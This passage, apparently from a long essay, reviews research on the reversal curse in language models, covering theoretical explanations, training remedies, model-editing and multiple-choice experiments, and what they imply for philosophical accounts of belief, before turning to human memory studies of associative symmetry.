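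The proof assumes the weights start at zero and each entity is a single token. To check whether the result holds beyond one layer, the researchers trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The probability of the right answer in the untrained direction stayed the same or fell. They also measured how strongly each token made the model expect its partner. These scores were large for every trained direction and close to zero for the untrained ones.

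A training objective that treated both orders alike would avoid the problem, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would also teach the model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall".

The reversal curse could also arise because models don't know which relations are converses of each other, but Guo and colleagues' experiment with the words "father" and "child" counted against this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from models trained on artificial facts, where pretraining could not have affected the result. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

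### A remedy that adds no information

Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer whose weights include the product of two matrices. Gradient descent on such a product tends towards a solution that fits the training data with a small "nuclear norm", a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple structure. They proved that when the training data contains only forward facts, this solution gives every candidate name the same score on a reverse question. For example, the model may narrow the answer to the wives but score them all equally. This agrees with Experiment 1, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

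Their remedy, the Identity Bridge, adds training statements that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which weights are simplest. The weights must now lead from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob, as well as from Alice to Bob. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm also leads from Bob to Alice, so the right name gets the highest score.

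The proof assumes that the embedding for "wife" is the exact negative of the embedding for "husband". Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealised version of what pretraining teaches. The model therefore starts with the information that the two relations are converses, and only has to apply it to a new couple.

The researchers tested the remedy on a Llama model with a billion weights, using 100 randomly matched pairs of names. With the literal version, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and about 60% of the time it answered that the wife of Bob was Bob. The remedy worked only when they rewrote the sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Repeating the forward facts also helped. With six copies of each, accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%.

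The result also depended heavily on the names. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number, but only 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45.

The remedy is therefore fragile, but the result matters because no training example put Bob's name before Alice's. The model had learned that Alice's husband is Bob and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and it combined these facts about half the time. So next-token training can sometimes teach the reverse direction, even if it usually doesn't.

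### How a model represents an entity

In the four-word table, the scores in row a determine what the model predicts after a, and the scores in column a determine when it predicts a. Nothing connects the row to the column, although both concern the same word. Wang and Sun think transformers have a similar problem with people and things.

Wang and Sun began with models that represented each entity by a single learnable embedding instead of a name. Each fact consisted of an entity, a relation and another entity. They trained the models on facts about one group of entities in both directions, and on facts about another group in only one direction. They then tested the missing directions using mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on. The models scored between 0.810 and 0.975 without any special training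 method.

These scores are slightly inflated, because Wang and Sun reported the best result on the test facts at any point in training. They also seem to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose models had one token for each entity and failed. Depth does not explain the difference, since Wang and Sun's one-layer models also succeeded. The amount of training may explain it, because their models trained for three million steps on facts about thousands of entities, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 340 training sentences in their main experiment. The proof does not rule out Wang and Sun's result, because it assumes that training adjusts the table of scores directly, so that each row changes independently. This need not be true of a model with shared embeddings.

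Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0%, whatever the model's depth.

They conjecture two causes, the first of which is inconsistency. A transformer represents a person in its lower layers when it reads their name, and in its upper layers when it is about to produce that name. If training does not connect these two representations, what the model learned about Barrington when reading her name cannot help it produce her name.

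The other is entanglement, meaning that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose a and b are the representations of two people, and α and β are the patterns of activity from which one layer produces them. For a training step of size η that reduces the error L, Wang and Sun derive

change in a = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) · ∂L/∂b

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error for a. The second moves a in the direction that would reduce the error for b, by an amount that depends on how much α and β overlap. Similar names are likely to produce overlapping patterns, so learning about one Daphne could change the representation of another.

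To test the conjecture about inconsistency, the researchers built a model that predicts the next entity's representation instead of its name, so that it uses the same representation when reading about an entity and when predicting it. This model could reverse many of the facts, but it did worse as they added layers or let more entities share a token, as we would expect if entanglement also matters. Adding a memory layer, which in effect gave each name a separate stored representation, improved the results considerably. The same layer did not help a standard transformer, so reducing entanglement seems to help only once the representations are consistent.

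This is good evidence that the two problems can prevent reversal, but weaker evidence that they do so in commercial models. The names and facts were artificial, and the researchers had to know in advance where in the model each entity's representation would form. The memory layer also assumes that every name belongs to a different entity, so it would make it harder for a model to learn that Cicero and Tully are the same man. Wang and Sun acknowledge this problem for synonyms in general.

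### Training the missing direction

The simplest remedy is to put both orders in the training data. Olga Golovneva and colleagues proposed "reverse training", which adds copies of the training text with the order reversed. Guo and colleagues divide sentences into meaningful chunks and train on them in different orders. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues have a language model write out the reversed statements, which it can do when the facts are in its prompt. In the four-word table, these methods all raise W[b, a] by giving the model sentences in which a follows b. Wang and Sun object that this avoids the problem, since the model still stores the two directions separately.

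Other remedies change what the model has to predict. In masked language modelling, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens in a sentence using the text on both sides. Given "___ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", it has to predict Daphne Barrington from the description. Masked diffusion models are trained in a similar way, but they generate whole texts by starting with blanks and filling them in over several rounds. The reversal curse affects them less than it affects autoregressive models.

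Masked models practise predicting A from B, which is what a reverse question requires, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that this only partly explains why they are less prone to the curse. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to fill the gap in "___ is B", where B comes after the gap, while in the reverse question, "B is ___", B comes before it. The explanation leaves out why practice with one arrangement helps with the other.

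The paper's answer, for a model with one layer, is that the contribution of B to the score for A is a product of two numbers:

contribution = α · Y[A, B]

Y[A, B] is how strongly B supports A as the answer, wherever B is in the sentence. α is the model's attention from the gap to B, which depends on B's position. Training the model to fill in "___ is B" with A raises Y[A, B], and the model uses the same number for the reverse question, "B is ___". It can then answer that question as long as α is also large enough when B comes first.

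The researchers trained one-layer models on sequences with the target always before the clue, then tested them with the order reversed. The masked models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while a next-token model of similar size scored 0%. How a model encodes position made a large difference, as the theory predicts. On ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% for an encoding that mixes position into the stored information. It was 43.1% for RoPE, an encoding common in current models that affects only attention, and 99.8% for ALiBi, which also affects only attention but in a simpler way.

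LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, showed the same tendency. When the researchers fine-tuned it on facts about parents and children in one order, the probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose steadily but stayed below that for forward questions.

The model uses the number Y[A, B] to recall A from B in either word order. The paper describes this number as shared storage, but recalling B from A uses a different number, Y[B, A], which the model learns from examples that hide B instead of A. A masked model of this kind can therefore answer both questions about a fact while storing the two directions separately.

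### One entry or two

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* looks for such separate storage inside trained models. It compares standard next-token training with masked language modelling, and with a method that gives a next-token model the same practice at filling gaps. In this third method, each training example is a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence, which the model has to predict. When a gap falls on the name, as in "___ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*," the model has to produce Barrington's name after reading the description, which is very close to answering the reverse question.

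They used four sets of facts, including the invented celebrities from Experiment 1. Most facts appeared in both directions, to teach the models that the relations are reversible. The test covered facts that had appeared only in the forward direction. Next-token training scored near 0%. The other two methods scored as follows on three of the sets.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with gaps | Either method, if the name or other source is never hidden |
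|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tokens, such as "A > B" | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows results from a version of training that hid the relation or the second entity but never the first entity, which the paper calls the source. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets, even though masked language modelling still let the model use text on both sides of a gap. The model therefore had to be trained to predict the source, as well as being shown both halves of a fact together.

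For masked language modelling, even this practice was not always enough. On the artificial tokens, only the version that hid the source and the second entity together succeeded reliably. Another experiment tested whether the model also needed practice at predicting the second entity. The researchers trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B" and never hid B, so B was visible whenever the model predicted A. Although the model had seen these sentences many times, it scored 0% when asked to complete "A >".

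A model might pass the reverse test by associating A with B without learning how they are related. To check this, the researchers gave their successful models prompts such as "glon are more dangerous than", for which "femp" would be the wrong answer. The models never gave the associated answer. They had learned to produce it only when the relation and word order made it correct.

The researchers then asked whether these models had one record of each fact or two. For 20 facts, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the matching reverse question. The two states were far apart. In the masked model, they differed about as much as the states for unrelated facts did.

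States can be far apart and still be systematically related. If a model had a general way to reverse facts, the difference between a fact's forward and reverse states might look similar for every fact. The researchers trained a linear probe, which can detect only simple patterns, to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. For next-token training with gaps, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a change to an unrelated fact. For masked language modelling, it could not distinguish a reversal from a change to another fact about the same source. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries, even though they can answer questions in both directions.

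The conclusion fits the result about prediction targets, but the measurements do not establish it. As the researchers say, the probe could have missed a nonlinear relation between the states. The states also came from just before the model wrote B in one case and A in the other, so we would expect them to differ somewhat even if both answers came from a single record. The scores also reflect differences between the models, not just between training methods. On the celebrities and the invented words, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the others were versions of Gemma 3 with four billion. Only the tests on artificial tokens used models of comparable design trained from scratch. All of these models are tiny compared with current commercial systems.

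If the researchers are right, a model that can answer in both directions stores each direction of a pair as an independent association, as people do according to one view of human memory.

### What happens when someone changes a stored fact

Editing a fact in a model's weights is another way to test whether the model stores the two directions separately. Suppose an edit changes Ann's husband from Bob to Carl. The edit should also make Ann the answer to who Carl's wife is if the model stores the marriage in one place, but should leave that answer unchanged if it stores each direction separately.

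Editing experiments usually support the view that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a well-known method for editing facts in a model, and they later developed a version that changes many facts at once. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that these and other methods suffer from the reversal curse, and that an editor who wants to change both directions has to edit each one.

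But the paper's own experiments show that this need not happen. The researchers trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each, with eight relations such as husband, mother and son. They gave all the facts for half of the families, but for the other half they left out who was whose father or mother. A model could work out the missing facts from the ones it was given, since a woman's husband is the father of her son.

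Researchers trained 27 models with different amounts of weight decay. All of them learned the training facts perfectly. With little weight decay, no model could reliably supply the facts missing from the training data. With more weight decay, some models got nearly all of these facts right while others still failed, even at the same setting. The successful models had a structure in which flipping the matrix for "husband" gives the matrix for "wife". Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" also gave the matrix for "father", so the structure supported combining relations as well as reversing them.

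They then edited the models to change one woman's husband at a time. The edit itself almost always succeeded, whether or not the model had the reversal curse. The related facts, the new husband's wife and the children's father, usually changed too in models without the curse but rarely did in models with it. How clearly a model had the matrix structure correlated with how well its edits carried over, accounting for about 94% of the variation.

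This is the best evidence that a language model can store a fact in a form that works in both directions, but it comes from small models trained only on tidy family facts, half of them with every relation spelled out. The researchers say they do not know whether large pretrained models have anything similar, and they doubt that all knowledge takes this form. The finding agrees with Ma and colleagues' result that the right amount of weight decay helps. In both cases, pressure to keep the weights small seems to favour solutions that connect the two directions over those that memorise each one.

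### What the entries would mean for representationalism

Evidence about storage matters more to representationalists than to dispositionalists or interpretationists, though representationalists such as Fodor did not have these experiments in mind.

The question of belief would be easiest to settle if a model stored a fact as a single entry and used it in both directions. The family models without the reversal curse come close, since they have a representation for each person and for the relation, and can combine these with others. It would be natural to say that such a model has one belief about a couple, which can be expressed as "Ann's husband is Bob" or "Bob's wife is Ann". But a model that fails on reverse questions after fine-tuning shows no sign of storing the new fact this way.

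If a model stores "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries, whether it has two beliefs depends on the account of content. On a fine-grained account, the entries differ in content, so a model trained only on "A is B" has only one of the two beliefs, and remedies that train the missing direction teach it the other. This is the weak version of the view that the model lacks the belief. On a coarse account, the entries have the same content, so the model has one belief stored twice, much as someone might write the same appointment in two diaries. A model trained in only one direction has stored the belief once, but still has it.

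Editing a model exposes a drawback of the diary comparison. If the edit changes only one entry, the model might answer that Ann's husband is Carl but that Bob's wife is Ann. On the coarse account, it would then have contradictory beliefs in separate parts, as Lewis did about Nassau Street.

The remaining possibility is that the weights don't store the fact at all, only a tendency for one word to follow another. The four-word table is a clear example. If the model ignored the verb, "a loves b" and "a hates b" would produce the same high score for b after a, so the score represents neither. The one-layer transformer of Zhu and colleagues has the same problem. By their formula, its prediction depends only on the entity and not on the arrow, so it would give B after "A ←" as readily as after "A →". A representationalist should deny that either model has a belief about how A and B are related.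 Since both models still show the reversal curse perfectly, we cannot infer from the curse alone whether a larger model has such a belief.

Larger models do store something that depends on the relation. Guo and colleagues' model learned who someone's father was and could then answer a question that used the word "child", so it had stored more than a link between two names. That still isn't enough for a representationalist to call it a belief, because a belief should also affect the other conclusions the model draws.

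Changing a woman's husband in the family models with the reversal curse did not change who they gave as her children's father. This does not show that their entries have no such effect, because the models had learned the father's name as a separate fact, and that entry would survive the edit whatever the husband entry represented. A fairer test would edit a fact whose consequences the model had never learned separately, then ask about those consequences in questions that mention the person whose entry had changed.

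## Whether the fact shows when the model is given both halves

A model that can't produce Daphne Barrington's name from the title of her film might still have learned a weak link from the film to her. This link might make her name slightly more probable, help the model pick it from a list, or help the model learn the reversed fact faster.

### The probability of the right name

Berglund and colleagues looked for such a link in GPT-3's probabilities. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they averaged the log-probability of the right name over the ten test wordings and compared it with the average for a random wrong name from the training set. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and none of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference between the right name and the random one.

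In eleven of the runs, the right name was less probable than the random names, by about 0.6 on average. This doesn't show that training on "A is B" teaches a model to avoid A, because all twelve runs used the same 30 facts, so they aren't independent tests, and the random names may have had an advantage. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities. The model always preferred names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. Some of the random names in the GPT-3 test may also have been names that model had learned to produce.

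With only 30 pairs, the test could easily miss a small effect. The reported averages and p-values imply that nine of the twelve runs rule out an average advantage for the right name of more than about two and a half times, but not a smaller one. The right name typically had a probability of about 1 in 36,000 (a log-probability of about −10.5). Even doubling that probability would not lead the model to produce the name, but the increase would still be a trace of the fact.

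A better comparison would keep the name the same and change the description, so that it wouldn't matter if some names were more probable to begin with. Berglund and colleagues did this in their prompt-tuning experiment, which used only the fact about Barrington. Her name was about as probable after other people's descriptions as after her own. But prompt tuning doesn't change the model's weights, so this result is only weak evidence about what fine-tuning stores.

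One of the test prompts weakens the defence, suggested by Berglund and colleagues, that a model might infer "B is A" without producing it. The prompt asked who fits the description and left a space for the answer, where anyone who knew the name would write it. If the model had inferred the reversed fact and could use it to predict what such a person would write, the name should have become more probable.

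### Choosing the name from four options

The results are very different when the model can see the right name. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the invented celebrities whose facts appeared in only one order. It then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. All four options came from facts stated in the same order, so the right one didn't stand out as the only name the model had learned to produce.

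The table shows results for Llama-2 7B. The score for open questions is the percentage of the right answer's words that appeared in the reply. The score for multiple-choice questions is the percentage answered correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92.3 | 65.3 |
| Name first | Name | 0.3 | 64.8 |
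| Description first | Description | 6.5 | 28.2 |
| Description first | Name | 93.6 | 26.8 |

The model usually chose the correct name when it couldn't produce that name itself, but did little better than chance with names it could produce. The other five models chose the correct name 70% to 78% of the time for name-first facts and 22% to 31% of the time for description-first facts. Two models with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern.

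Before fine-tuning, the two Llama-2 models correctly answered 94% to 99.8% of such multiple-choice questions about real celebrities, so these questions were not too hard for them in general. Even after 20 passes through the description-first facts instead of three, the models still chose at about chance.

### Starting from the names

A model can choose Barrington from the list by recalling her description from her name, even if it has no link from the film to her. This method fails for facts the model learned with the description first, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, because the model doesn't recall the symphony from his name.

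To see how the models reached their answers, the researchers asked them to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When the question gave a description and asked for a name, the fact they wrote began with a name 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the facts. One model, asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, wrote that Xavier Pendleton did and chose him, although it correctly named Hawthorne when given no options. By one measure of influence, names also affected the answer more than descriptions did in the models' middle and later layers.

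The written answers don't fit this explanation perfectly. If the models were recalling a description for each name, writing it down should have helped, but for name-first facts it lowered Llama-2 7B's score on choosing the name from 64.8% to 56.5%, and another model's from 72.3% to 33.0%. Perhaps the models did worse because they were prompted for a single fact, so they had to choose one name before recalling its description. Without the written step, they could process all four names at once.

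Another experiment in the paper, meant to find a remedy, gives better evidence. The researchers retrained Llama-2 7B by having it fill in gaps using the text on both sides. For name-first facts, its score on open questions asking for the name rose from 0.3 to 92.1, but it chose the right name from four options only 55.2% of the time, less often than before. For description-first facts, it still couldn't recall the description from the name, and it still chose at chance. Learning to recall names from descriptions therefore didn't help it choose, as we would expect if choosing depends on recalling descriptions from names.

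Lampinen and colleagues also gave their model a choice of four names, but they didn't put the names in the prompt. They gave it a description, calculated how probable each name was as a continuation, and counted the most probable as its choice. Accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model assigned higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce. This bias arose because their training set included facts in both orders, so the near-zero score exaggerates the contrast with *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. But narrowing the choice to four names clearly isn't enough for the model to pick the right one, and the names probably have to be in the prompt.

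Lampinen and colleagues did find some reversal after ordinary fine-tuning when the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge. They trained the model on a hierarchy of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones, and it reversed statements such as "birds include eagles" more often than chance. They suggest that related facts helped. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model conclude that eagles are birds without reversing anything. The model has no such related facts about Barrington's film to help it identify her.

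The tendency to start from names may come from pretraining. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* sampled about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention people by name, and a model classified the name as the subject in 76.9% of the valid ones. The length of the names doesn't seem to explain this tendency, which persisted when the researchers used names about as long as the descriptions. It also appeared with invented books, where models could choose correctly only if the title came before the plot in training.

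### Whether association is enough

A model might choose Barrington only because her name and her description appeared together in training, without understanding how they are related. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* argues against this explanation because the names and descriptions in the description-first facts also appeared together, and models couldn't match those. This rules out a simple count of which words occur together, which would ignore their order.

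Passing the test doesn't rule out a one-way association. The name "Daphne Barrington" might make the model more likely to predict "director" and "Journey" even if it doesn't represent that she directed the film. That would be enough to pass, because the wrong options were people with unrelated descriptions.

A harder test would train the model on several people connected with the film, such as its director, its leading actor and a critic who disliked it, and then ask which of them is the director. If the model had learned only that each person was connected with the film, it would have to guess. A model that passed would have learned more than which words go together, though it could still have passed by recalling each person's description from their name.

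### Newer models

Multiple-choice results for recent models look even better. Calderon and colleagues made their questions about Wikipedia facts multiple-choice by adding three wrong answers of the same type and a similar theme. With reasoning off, nine of the thirteen models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones and the other four did about equally well on both, although nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions when they were open-ended. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

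That conclusion goes further than the results. The options include what the article mentioned first, so the model can recall the rest of the fact in the forward direction. A model trained on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" can recall the club when "Oasis" is among the options. Its training data may also contain the fact in both orders, so the experiment can't show whether recent models still fail to choose names they can produce. The evidence for that failure comes from Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models released in 2023 and 2024.

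Calderon and colleagues compare their result to the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer predict that they will recognise it. But the researchers didn't ask the models to make this prediction. The models could choose the correct option without having had any sign beforehand that they knew the answer.

### Recalling a word without recognising it

People, too, sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall. In 1973, Tulving and Donald Thomson described experiments in which people studied words next to weakly related ones, such as "cold" next to "ground". Later, the experimenters gave them a strongly related word, such as "hot", and asked what it brought to mind. People often came up with "cold" but failed to recognise it as a word they had studied. When they saw "ground" again, many recalled "cold". Tulving and Thomson argued that a cue helps only if the person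 stored it along with the word.

The model learned Uriah Hawthorne's name after his description, so the description is a good cue for the name, but not the reverse. This might seem to explain why the model can name him but not choose him.

But the multiple-choice question includes the description, so the model still has the good cue. In Tulving and Thomson's recognition test, people weren't shown "ground". A failure like the model's would be seeing "ground" with four words, including "cold", and being unable to say which had been paired with it. Their results give no reason to expect that. The tasks also differ, since people had to say whether a word had been in the study list, whereas the model has to say whom a description fits.

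### How the three views fare

The philosophers who developed the three views didn't apply them to these experiments. The table lists what we would expect under each view when the model is given the description and asked for the name.

| Result for Llama-2 7B | The model lacks the belief | The model has it but can reach it from one side only | There is no single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first, open question: 0.3 | Expected | Expected | Counts against belief |
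| Name first, four options: 64.8 | Expected if the name prompts forward recall | Expected, because the right cue is in the list | Counts towards belief |
| Description first, open question: 93.6 | Expected, from a habit or from a belief in the forward statement | Expected | Counts towards belief |
| Description first, four options: 26.8 | Surprising, unless the model has only a habit that the options disrupt | Surprising, because the question includes the right cue | Counts against belief, but the view gives no reason to expect it |

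The model's success at choosing Barrington counts somewhat against the strong version of the first view, which says the model has only a habit. To choose her, the model has to compare what it recalls from her name with the question, so it uses what it learned for more than recitation. A defender of the view can reply that the model only has to match words.

Defenders of the weak version can say that the model believes Barrington is the director, recalls this when given her name, and then works out that the director is Barrington. But they can no longer say that the model, unlike the student who forgets Vientiane, shows no sign of recognising the answer. They would have to argue that recognising it this way isn't enough.

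The view that the model has the belief but can reach it from only one side easily explains why it chooses Barrington. The Hawthorne result is much harder to explain, because the description that lets the model recall his name is still in the question. A defender of the view has to say that the model stops using the description when the question includes a list of names. The written answers support this claim, so it isn't merely ad hoc. But the model's access to the fact then depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on which half of the fact it is given. Elga and Rayo's access table would need separate rows for questions with and without options, which would make it less of an explanation.

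A dispositionalist can count choosing the right name as a disposition that goes with belief. The model would then come closer to believing the fact about Barrington than the one about Hawthorne, even though it answers open questions about both equally well in the order it learned them. An interpretationist would predict that if the model believes Hawthorne composed the symphony and is trying to answer correctly, it will choose him, but it doesn't. An interpreter could learn to predict this failure only by studying how such models behave, because nothing about rational belief explains it.

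In the reversal experiments, the main reason for thinking that the model believes anything about the fact is that it answers open forward questions well. But with Hawthorne, the model answers these questions well and still fails to pick the same answer from a list. Anyone who attributes the forward belief should therefore check that the model can use the fact in other ways.

### Learning the reversed fact

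Psychologists can also find memories that recall and recognition tests miss by teaching the material again and measuring whether people learn it faster than new material. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) applied this test to a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

Zhou taught the model invented facts, then trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten the first ones. For comparison, other copies of the model had learned the same names and answers without the facts connecting them, or had learned a wrong answer to each question. Zhou then taught all the copies the right answers. The copies that had originally learned the facts improved faster in all three training runs, while those that had learned wrong answers showed no advantage over copies that had never learned the facts. This suggests that the particular connection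 between name and answer helped, not just practice with similar questions. The effect was modest, with relearning taking about 18% fewer training steps than learning facts the model had never seen.

The copies that had learned the facts also started with a small advantage, because they hadn't completely forgotten them. They still relearned the facts faster after Zhou adjusted for this.

These facts were stated in the same direction both times. To look for a trace of the reversed fact, researchers could train one group of models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and a second group on the same names and descriptions paired differently. They would then teach both groups the first group's facts with the description first. If the first group learned faster, its earlier training must have left something that helps it get from the film to Barrington.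 In the four-word table, training on "a b" doesn't change the scores that predict what follows b, so it would give no such advantage.

Nobody seems to have done this experiment with a language model. In the closest work, *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained very small transformers on pairs of random strings. Several strings A shared the same partner B, and a short code showed which A was wanted. Models that first learned to get from A to B then learned the reverse 1.31 times as fast as usual when 36 strings shared a partner, but only 0.75 times as fast when five did.

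These results are weak evidence about whether a trace exists. Each comparison comes from a single training run, and learning times in similar experiments by Sahasrabudhe varied widely between runs. There was also no comparison group that had learned the same strings in different pairs, so we can't tell whether any benefit came from the pairs themselves or from familiarity with the strings.

A model that learns slowly could still have a trace of the fact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that a network can take longer to relearn some rules than an untrained network takes to learn them, because it first has to undo training that made them improbable. A similar obstacle could arise in the reversal experiments, since fine-tuning may strongly bias a model towards the names it was trained to produce. Models trained on differently paired names would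 have the same bias, so they are a fairer comparison than an untrained model.

If models trained on the true pairs did learn faster, swapping layers between models could show whether any trace of the reversed fact was in the layers that process the film's title or in those that produce Barrington's name. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which used relearning to look for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, swapped layers to locate the models' advantage.

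An advantage would support the view that ordinary training stores more of the reversed fact than the model's answers show. It would not establish that the model already believed the reversed fact, since a small change in the weights could speed up learning without affecting anything the model says or does. Finding no advantage would fit the evidence in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models store each direction separately.

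## How people recall pairs forwards and backwards

Most people who know the alphabet have to stop and think when someone asks which letter comes before R. They still know the alphabet, so a model might likewise believe that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* and be unable to name her when asked who directed the film. This comparison is useful only if people learn facts about a person the way they learn the alphabet.

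Berglund and colleagues begin their paper by claiming that anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Later they compare the reversal curse to the difficulty people have reciting the alphabet or a poem backwards. Both observations are plausible, but they concern different kinds of memory. Psychologists have found that direction matters much more when people recall a sequence than when they recall a pair.

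### Sequences and pairs

Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found it harder to recall a memorised list backwards than forwards. In one of these, from 1995, Shu Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. This suggests that people may recall a list differently in each direction.

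People still favor forward order when they may recall a list in any order. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reports that after recalling one word, people are about twice as likely to continue with the next word in the list as with the previous one. This holds for younger and older adults, for short and long lists, and even when a demanding task separates each word from the next.

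GPT-4 has trouble giving the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, much as people have trouble recalling the previous line of a poem. This is weak evidence about belief, because someone who can't recall the previous line may still believe everything the poem says.

Pairs are a better comparison for a name and a description. In cued recall, people study pairs of items, then see one member of a pair and have to supply the other. Between 1962 and 1966, Bennet Murdock gave people short lists of word pairs and tested some pairs forwards and others backwards. People were nearly as accurate in one direction as in the other, whether he tested them early or late and whether they had seen the pairs once or three times. In 1966, Bruce Ekstrand reviewed the research of that period and concluded that "if symmetry is not the rule, asymmetry will be very small".

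Some pairs are easier to recall in one direction, often for reasons unrelated to the order of study. People who have studied an adjective with a noun recall the pair better when the noun is the cue, whichever word came first. A word may also be hard to produce from any cue. In some older experiments, people had to say the second word of each pair repeatedly during study, which made that word easier to produce later and so gave forward recall an advantage.

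Competition from other associations can have a similar effect. If A already reminds someone of five other things and B of only two, B will be the better cue, even if studying the pair linked them equally in both directions. This might explain why a student can say what Vientiane is but can't name the capital of Laos. "Vientiane" is an unfamiliar word to produce, and "Laos" may remind her of several other places.

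### One link or two

The equal accuracy surprised psychologists, many of whom had assumed that learning connects a stimulus to a response but not the response to the stimulus. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed associative symmetry, the hypothesis that people store a studied pair as one link they can use in both directions. The rival hypothesis, independent associations, is that each direction has its own link. George Wolford defended a strong version of it in 1971, in which the two links succeed or fail independently.

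Kahana writes γ_f for the strength that the link from A to B gains when someone studies a pair, and γ_b for the strength that the link from B to A gains. Under associative symmetry, the two are equal for every pair, whereas under independent associations they vary separately from pair to pair, though they may have the same average.

The four-word table trained on "a b" is an extreme case, in which γ_b is always zero. Independent associations would permit this, but people who study pairs can usually recall A from B, whether they form one link or two.

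As Wolford pointed out, equal accuracy is compatible with both hypotheses, since two separate links may be equally strong on average. Kahana therefore tested each pair twice, once in each direction, and asked whether people recalled the *same* pairs both times. He measured the agreement with a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

a is the number of pairs recalled on both tests, d is the number recalled on neither, and b and c are the numbers recalled only on one test and only on the other. Q is 1 if the two tests agree on every pair, and 0 if success on one test doesn't help predict success on the other.

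Suppose someone studies 100 pairs and recalls 50 of them in each direction. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| How the person stores the pairs | Both directions | Forward only | Backward only | Neither | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link per pair | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Two links per pair, unrelated in strength | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Two links per pair, both stronger for half of the pairs | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 | 0.91 |

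In the last row, the person pays close attention to 50 pairs and little attention to the rest. Each link works 90% of the time for the first group and 10% for the second. The links are still separate, but attention strengthens or weakens both together, so Q is high.

Kahana recognised this problem and also tested pairs twice in the same direction, which shows how closely two tests agree when they certainly use the same link. If the forward and backward links are separate, tests in opposite directions should agree less than tests in the same direction. He found that Q was close to 1 for both, and Caplan and colleagues (2006) also describe the two correlations as nearly equal.

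This is good evidence for associative symmetry, but the comparison isn't very sensitive. In the last row of the table, separate links lower Q only from 1 to 0.91, and lapses of attention during a test may lower it by as much.

Kahana's result also implies that one-way recall is less typical of people than the student suggests. Someone who can recall B from A can usually recall A from B, and someone who fails in one direction will probably fail in the other.

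### When the two words are related

Most of these experiments used random pairs of words, whereas the parts of a fact are meaningfully related. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", with related ones, such as "teacher" and "classroom", in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*.

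People studied 30 pairs of each kind, mixed together, and then took a series of tests on all of them. The tests alternated between giving the first word of each pair and giving the second, starting with the first. After each answer, people saw the complete pair again. If a pair has one link, this practice should help on the next test even though the direction has changed, but if the pair has two, it should help only when the same direction is tested again.

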